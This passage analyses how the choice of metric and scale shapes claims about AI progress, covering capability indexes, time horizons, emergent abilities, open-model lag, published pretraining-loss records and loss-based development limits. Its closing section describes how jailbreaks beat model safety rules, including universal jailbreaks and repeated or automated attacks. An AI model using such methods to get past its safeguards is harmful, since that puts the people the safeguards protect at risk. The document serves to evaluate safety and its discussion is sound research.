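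ECI, like Epoch AI's mathematics index, uses a logistic curve to turn benchmark scores into ability, and the shape of that curve determines the size of the intervals. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the second rise would count as 1.65 times the first. ECI's developers found that such a line fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). They also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by the later step. Sparse data on older models may explain the mismatch, but Lewis sees no reason to expect ECI's intervals to match anyone's impression of progress.

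Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem and worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis calculates that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If ECI doesn't fully correct for that, steady progress would look like the acceleration ECI shows in 2024. In METR's task suite, models' raw scores similarly begin to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the single-step questions end and the longer tasks begin. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer tests may simply separate models better and the statistics may handle them correctly.

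Pretraining loss has natural units, and Lewis compares it to reaction time or vocabulary size in people. Both can be measured exactly and are related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. Learning a thousand more words means much more to a person who knows 2,000 than to one who knows 30,000.

Time horizons are the hardest case for Lewis, because hours have a true zero and a two-hour task really is twice as long as a one-hour task. Vaintrob counts them among the few measures with natural units. Lewis replies that human working time may itself be a distorted measure of difficulty:

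time needed ∝ 10^(difficulty of the task − ability of the person)

Psychologists find roughly this pattern when they time people on tests. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, but few people would call them that many times as able. If the formula holds, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons, and the exponential comes more from how people's working times vary than from how AI improves.

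If capability is measured in hours, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would also count as a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. Someone who values AI by the length of the jobs it can take over could accept that result, but it is much less plausible as a statement about intelligence.

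### Linear and log axes

The trend on an ECI chart is a fairly straight line, while time horizons on a linear axis curve sharply upwards. Lewis regards the two charts as nearly the same picture, since ECI is closely related to the logarithm of the horizon. The data can show which axis makes the trend straight, but not whether people should place equal value on each extra hour or on each doubling.

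The choice of axis also affects what readers take from a chart. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis et al., 2020) reports an experiment with about 2,000 US residents. Half saw a graph of US COVID-19 deaths on a linear axis, and half saw the same data on a log axis. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group. The log group also made less accurate predictions.

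The mistake is easy to make because a log axis squeezes large values together. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 takes up less height than one from 1,000 to 3,000, although it is five times as large. The participants were members of the public looking at charts of deaths, so specialists may do better with charts of AI progress. But those charts also circulate widely among the public, and a straight line on a log axis can easily look like modest, steady growth.

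### Sudden jumps from smooth improvement

The choice of metric can also create or remove a sudden jump in measured capability. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They catalogued 137 examples. On three-digit addition, a well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

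Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many such jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all L tokens of an answer are right is

accuracy = p^L, where p = e^(−loss per token)

In the following invented example, the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

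| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | Average wrong tokens in ten | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

Per-token accuracy improves gradually, but the exact-match score stays near zero for the first three models and then rises rapidly. On a 100-question test, the two smallest models would almost certainly both score zero, which hides the difference between them. A log axis reverses the impression of a late rise because it shows relative gains, and the largest relative gain in the last column is the first, at about 3,000-fold.

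Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. The jumps largely disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

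Later researchers found that this explains only some of the jumps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong tokens has its own faults. A model that answers an addition problem with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew one chart on a log axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks smooth.

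Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks on which performance jumped even when answers could earn partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) used two large sets of exam questions to test models at points throughout training. Both accuracy and the probability the models gave to the correct answer began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

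Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that may reconcile some of these results. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some models had learned the task and others had not, and this split remained under a continuous metric. A model's chance of learning the task rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one model at each size could therefore see either a leap or a gradual rise, depending on luck.

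For someone who needs the whole answer to be right, a jump in exact-match accuracy is a real jump in usefulness, regardless of how per-token accuracy changes. The smooth metric is more useful to a forecaster because it can show improvement before the jump, but it may not predict the jump precisely enough to act on. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, even a perfect forecast of one smoother metric would predict exact-match accuracy too noisily to be useful.

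### When cheap models catch up with expensive ones

Metrics can also determine whether two groups of models appear to converge. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one that always spends the same amount. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the second developer's effective compute also grows, but more slowly. The paper shows that the difference in loss between their models first widens and then shrinks towards zero. The gap peaks after about three years under the main assumptions, and after about ten with an older scaling law.

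Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which other metrics behave this way. Let P(C) be the performance a developer gets from effective compute C, and assume that more compute never makes it worse. If the two developers start with compute C₀ and theirs grows by factors of b and a per year, with b > a > 1, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If P has an upper limit, this gap always shrinks to zero. A score that keeps rising but can't pass a limit must approach some value, and the slower developer eventually has enough compute to get arbitrarily close to it. Because this follows from the limit alone, whatever the skill, a shrinking gap in percent correct is weak evidence that the underlying abilities are converging.

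For metrics without a limit, the gap shrinks to zero if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The double logarithm is the dividing line because log(bᵗC₀) is t log b + log C₀. After many years the two developers' values of log C have a nearly constant ratio, log b / log a, and taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference. With the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, roughly 11.4 and 3.8 times a year, the difference settles at about 0.6. A metric that grows in proportion to log C, as ECI roughly does, leaves a gap that widens forever.

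Very few metrics in use are unbounded and still grow slowly enough to converge. Squaring the amount of compute, C, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

Bounded metrics such as accuracy and reliability can easily be converted into unbounded ones. Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀(error rate), which has no maximum. In this invented example, the cheap model's error rate falls by half every year and the expensive model's by three-quarters.

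| Year | Cheap model | Expensive model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 8 points | 0.3 |
| 2 | 92% | 98% | 6 points | 0.6 |
| 3 | 96% | 99.5% | 3.5 points | 0.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9% | 1.9 points | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 99.97% | 1.0 points | 1.5 |

From year 1, the gap between the models shrinks in accuracy but grows in nines. A user who asks single questions and checks the answers would hardly notice the difference in year 5, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs long chains of steps with no mistakes. If each step succeeds independently, a model with error rate ε has a 50% chance of completing log(0.5) / log(1 − ε) steps in a row. In year 5 that is 69 steps for the cheap model and about 2,200 for the expensive one.

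Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to METR's trend, starting both developers at GPT-4. Under their assumptions, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 7 by early 2031. Over the same period, the gap in time horizons grows from under 6 hours to about 1,300. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts, and they assume that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. The choice of metric still matters for policy, because restricting a rival's access to chips only delays the rival's success on a fixed task but could preserve a lasting lead in time horizons.

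### How far open-weight models lag behind

Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have less money than the leading closed labs. Analysts measure the capability gap between open and closed models in points, by comparing scores on the same day, or in months, by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the open model's score.

The gap in months is useful in answering Lewis's argument because it depends only on the order of the scores and their dates, so stretching or compressing parts of the scale doesn't change it. In the table of nines, the cheap model reaches 98% in year 4, two years after the expensive model, and the delay is the same whether the chart shows accuracy or nines. The delay and the gap in accuracy can also show opposite trends. In that example, the delay grows by six months every year even as the gap in accuracy closes.

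*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind the closed frontier in days. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Other estimates vary as much.

- Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average delay of four months on ECI, or 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.
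- *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the delay at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models.

Measuring the delay in months therefore provides a common unit, but the length of the delay still depends on the test. The longer delay on private benchmarks could arise because open models' public scores depend more on having seen similar questions, or because the private tests cover skills on which open models are weaker. Either way, a three-month delay in general benchmark scores doesn't imply a three-month delay in hacking ability.

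The gap in points between open and closed models changes quickly because models arrive one at a time. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for the best closed model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that its release would cut the gap from 12 points to 3. By December 4, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. Newer closed models or changes to the index could have widened the gap without Kimi getting any worse. An analyst could have reported near-parity or a wide gap, depending on the week they chose.

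Measuring in months doesn't make the trend easy to extrapolate either. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the delay between open and closed models to predict when an open model would reach the frontier. On the predicted day, Raschka measured the 93-day lag.

If frontier models gain v points a year and open models trail by a constant m months, the gap in points is v × m / 12. Doubling the frontier's pace therefore doubles the gap in points without changing the delay. The delay is useful for estimating how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, while a company deciding whether a free model is good enough today needs the difference in performance, preferably on its own work.

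### Judging a scale by what it predicts

A reader of Lewis's article replied that even temperature had no obvious scale. Thermometers made from different materials can disagree everywhere except at the points where their makers calibrated them to match. Scientists and engineers keep the measures that help them predict outcomes they care about. Vaintrob similarly suggests checking benchmarks against real-world results, or testing whether they predict the order in which models will master new tasks.

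Successful prediction is a good reason to trust a measure, but it only partly answers Lewis. Epoch AI's tests on later data showed that some trend lines forecast scores better than others. Suppose one of them correctly predicts when a model will reach 170 on ECI. The forecast would be equally correct if it were restated on a scale that kept scores in the same order but changed the gaps between them. Its success therefore supports the predicted date but doesn't show whether the last ten points were as large an advance as the ten before.

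A scale for AI capability would be easier to justify if it made many independent relationships simple at once. The temperature scale is justified partly in this way, since many materials expand almost evenly as they warm. There is some evidence of this for AI. Fogelson and colleagues note that a capability index built from many benchmarks rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But Lewis points out that other measures of AI progress follow curves of different shapes, and that AI has few fixed reference points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water.

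Directly measuring something people value gives a better but narrower answer. If a hospital cares about the number of wrong diagnoses, each one avoided is a meaningful unit, and the hospital can say whether the yearly reduction is accelerating. Lewis largely agrees, and considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. But revenue lags ability, and it also depends on adoption and competition. Revenue trends also can't be safely extrapolated, even though dollars are a clear unit. One reader remarked that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

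Many practical questions don't need an interval scale. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The questions of whether a model can do that, and when the next one could, concern thresholds and dates.

Lewis's argument is therefore compatible with specific claims, such as that METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024. But it undermines the inference from such claims to "AI capability is accelerating", unless the speaker can say why hours, points or odds are the right unit. A safety policy with a threshold of "twice as fast", like Anthropic's, also needs to justify its unit, because a doubling of pace on one scale can be a smaller or larger change on another.

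## Do different measures agree? The pretraining-loss data of 2026

A trend in AI capability is easier to believe when a second measure, built in a different way, shows it too. Pretraining loss is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks or on how long tasks take people, and a company can't improve it by paying for longer answers. But outsiders could rarely use it, because the leading companies kept their figures private.

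The pretraining-loss figures from OpenAI that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026 show a sharp speed-up in early 2026, when ECI and some other measures stayed on their earlier trends. Whether progress appears to have sped up or grown steadily therefore depends on whether one uses the loss data or the capability indexes, even though they cover the same months and some of the same models.

### What OpenAI published

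The record covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI tested each base model on the same held-out text, meaning text it had kept out of the training data, which came from its own codebase. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, the evaluator takes the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

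L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

L is also the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^L. The geometric mean of the probabilities that a model with loss L gives to the right tokens is e^(−L). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists the approximate losses in Pachocki's text, and the last two columns below follow from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
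|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models, by extrapolation | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki credits the unnamed model with the first of OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" in the range on the last line, but doesn't know what they will be.

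Loss fell very unevenly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, though it came out nearly three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen much further by GPT-6.2.

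### A sevenfold speed-up from a slow start

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The speed-up in this series is large however an analyst describes it. On METR's trend lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.07 in the previous three years or so. The sevenfold ratio is much less certain, because it divides by the earlier slope, which is close to zero. An earlier slope of 0.032 instead of 0.022 would give a ratio of 4.9, and a slope of 0.016 would give almost 10. METR's own range is four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*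 (2026). The difference between the slopes is more stable. With the later slope held at 0.156, the difference is 0.117 a year at a ratio of four and 0.140 at a ratio of ten.

The published values fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 for a model that Pachocki's text doesn't date, though the mathematics results suggest autumn 2026. If that date is right, the average fall over the whole period is about 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times METR's earlier slope and a little under two-fifths of its later one. Comparing 2026 with this average would give a speed-up of 2.6 times, though the average already includes the fast months.

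The slow baseline was itself uneven. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within a few months of each other, and the drop of 0.08 between them is larger than the whole fall along METR's line before 2026. The earlier record looks more like one big drop followed by a long flat stretch, with GPT-4.5 as an exception.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the flat stretch has a well-known cause: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and faults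 METR for not including it.

Catching up could explain the entire break without any lasting increase in the pace of research. Spread over the two stalled years and the nine months since February, the fall of 0.12 comes to about 0.04 a year, which is slower than the average for the whole record. If catching up is the cause, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Nine months of data are too few to tell this from a lasting speed-up, which would keep loss falling steeply.

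Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens for the same text makes each one harder to predict, so loss per token can hide a real improvement. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, correcting for it would add about 0.04 to the fall before 2026 and reduce the ratio from 7.1 to about 4. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

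### The same losses on other scales

The previous section's objection was that a nonlinear change of scale can create or remove a speed-up. We can use the loss data to test how much this matters in practice. If METR's line ends at 0.76 in November 2026, its slopes put it at about 0.88 in February 2026 and 0.95 in late 2022. We can then convert all three values to other scales.

| Scale | Yearly change before the break | Yearly change after | Ratio of rates |
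|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | −0.022 | −0.156 | 7.1 |
| Perplexity | −0.055 | −0.354 | 6.5 |
| Distance from a floor of 0, on a log axis | −2.4% | −17% | 7.9 |
| Distance from a floor of 0.5, on a log axis | −5% | −39% | 9.3 |
| Distance from a floor of 0.6, on a log axis | −7% | −52% | 10.3 |
| Equivalent compute, with a floor of 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 27-fold | 9.3 |

Perplexity makes the break slightly smaller, because the same fall in log-perplexity is worth less perplexity when the loss is already low.

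The floor is the lowest loss that any model could reach. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, such as arbitrary variable names. Subtracting the floor changes the slope on a log axis but not on a linear one, because a log axis shows proportional change, and a fall from 0.88 to 0.76 is a larger share of the remaining distance if the floor is high. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's dataset, as Aubard notes, though Pachocki's extrapolation implies it is no higher than about 0.68.

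Equivalent compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same improvement if nothing else had changed. Researchers usually relate loss to training compute C with a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the floor, and A and α are constants. Solving for C gives

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

The last row of the table assumes α = 0.15. A different α would change both growth figures but not the ratio between their logarithms, which depends only on the floor. The law also predicts that if compute grows by a constant percentage every year and methods stay the same, the distance from the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year. Even a straight-line fall in loss would require faster growth in compute or better methods.

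On these assumptions, OpenAI's base models improved before 2026 as if their training compute had grown 1.4-fold a year, far below the fivefold a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. The 1.4 figure depends on invented constants, but the size of the gap favours gw's view that OpenAI was not scaling up pretraining. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date, which would show directly how much of the 2026 fall came from larger runs.

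The break remains on all of these scales. The losses cover a narrow range, over which most smooth curves are nearly straight, so changing the scale can bend the trend only slightly unless the losses are close to the floor. Lewis's objection is therefore weaker against a speed-up in loss than against one in percent correct, but it still applies to inferring capability from loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

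The choice of test text may matter more than the choice of scale. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it gets no better at anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets and with public methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they considered loss on a fixed dataset unfair when the training data varied. Over the period, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If data matters that much, a change in OpenAI's mix of training data could explain part of the fall in loss in 2026. Losses on a second held-out text, such as medical articles or novels, would show whether the improvement was general.

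### Capability measures without a break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold speed-up in loss improvement should have some visible effect on capability scores. METR looked for this effect in ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI), part of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Techkoll, neither index changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. ECI's last clear break in trend came in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's loss was flat.

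Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had also risen at a constant rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Google's index is weaker evidence against OpenAI's break than ECI or MCI, because it concerns a different company's models. If companies speed up at different times, as nostalgebraist found for OpenAI and Anthropic, a steady index at Google is compatible with a sudden change at OpenAI.

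Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, and its reasoning model o3, from April 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect a base model's loss. Thinking at length doesn't affect it either, because the model must assign a probability to each token of a fixed text without working anything out first. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists this among Pachocki's points.

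In a research note of December 5, three METR staff members, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation along these lines. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on them depend on both abilities, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

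The explanation produces a straight trend only if the two kinds of progress offset each other. Suppose a capability index rises by 16 points a year, and each fall of 0.01 in loss adds one point. Before 2026, lower loss would supply about 2 points a year and better use of tokens the other 14. Afterwards, lower loss would supply almost all 16, so progress in using tokens would have had to nearly stop just as pretraining sped up. A company could produce a rough offset by moving staff and computing power from one to the other, but a nearly exact match would be a coincidence.

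The coincidence isn't needed if the link between loss and capability is weaker. Suppose a 0.01 fall in loss adds only a third of a point, and models' efficiency at using tokens keeps improving at the old rate. The index would then speed up from 16 points a year to about 20.5. After nine months it would be only 3.4 points higher than without the speedup, a difference that a few unusual models could easily hide, so the bend in the capability indexes would be too small to see so far.

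A test that makes models answer immediately and very briefly could help decide between these possibilities. If better use of tokens has been hiding the effect of pretraining, OpenAI's scores on this test should start rising faster in early 2026. If those scores don't speed up either, loss on OpenAI's code has more likely become a poor guide to general ability. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 also includes the effect of o3's longer answers, and loss can't be used to separate that from the effect of better training.

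### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record in response to OpenAI's. METR then added a comparison of the two records to its original analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

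This supports gw's view of the size of OpenAI's break, since Anthropic, which had no long stall, shows a milder one. But if catching up were the only cause, Anthropic should show no speed-up. The two records together fit a moderate speed-up at both companies, with OpenAI's looking much larger because it followed a stall. That would also fit METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. The evidence is thin, because METR describes Anthropic's change only as apparent.

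The levels of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies used different test texts and tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.61. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same text.

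### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki released the figures partly to support a safety proposal. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a current practice that he expects to become less reliable.

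How soon such a limit would take effect depends on which trend continues. If developers set it at 0.70, getting there from 0.76 would take less than five months at METR's slope since February 2026, about a year at the average slope since 2022, and almost three years at the slope before the break.

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would count those efficiency gains, which a cap on compute would miss.

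Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ECI scores but barely changed loss. Any loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but might have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, at the end of the year.

A limit would also change what companies do, and Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns about this. Companies that couldn't go further with pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the wait finding better training methods, so the first model trained after the limit was lifted could be a much larger step than usual. The loss record would then show a flat stretch followed by a sudden fall, as OpenAI's does now.

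Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, adds that a company could cheat by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test text while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. On the tokenizer problem, OpenAI employees said that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute directly, or require a delay before companies deploy new models.

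## Has resistance to jailbreaks improved?

Claims that AI is getting safer depend on the same kinds of choices as claims about capability. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. Whether models now resist jailbreaks better depends largely on how hard the attacker tries and who decides whether an attack worked.

There is strong evidence that resistance to jailbreaks has improved. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, the number of jailbreaks from the company's catalogue that worked fell across three successive Claude models, from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it could finish testing. Experts at the UK AI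 Security Institute (AISI) needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading system and over seven hours to jailbreak another that came out six months later.

But persistent attackers still succeed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system they tested. In 2026 they found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

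These findings are compatible, because a model can refuse a much larger share of attempts and still give in to someone who keeps trying.

### Success per attempt and success per budget

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Average attempts needed |
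|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 1,000 |

A model that moves from the first row to the second takes ten times as many attempts to break. An evaluator who allows one attempt would report a tenfold improvement, one who allows 100 would report a fall in the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 63%, and one who allows 1,000 would see no change. The improvement matters a great deal if each attempt is expensive or risks getting the attacker's account banned, but much less if the attacker can automate the attempts.

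As with METR's tasks, repeated attempts often aren't independent. Suppose jailbreak attempts succeed 1% of the time on average against each of three models. On the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of working. On the second, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest never work. On the third, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on 63% of requests with the first model, 10% with the second and 1% with the third. The per-attempt rate is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker can achieve.

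Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in Meta's older Llama 2 models. They tested 49 settings for output randomness. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% on most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to many requests that had almost none before.

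Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. But the gains can run out quickly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran an automated attack with up to three rounds of refinement. The first round produced over half of the successes, 247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. It would have produced about a third if every round had had the same small chance of success.

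Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates for single attempts with rates for at least one success in many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 responses per request and needed only one success, while the established method had a single response. Even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, compared with the 31% an earlier study reported for single attempts.

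### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which avoids having to choose a number of attempts. That time rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes for one system to over seven hours for another. AISI does not name the systems, and the comparison covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories of request. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

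Two systems are too few to establish a trend. A 40-fold rise in six months means a doubling time of about five weeks, and at that rate the figure would reach 280 hours after another six months. The two tests also involved different work. The experts broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. The ratio therefore partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and developing one.

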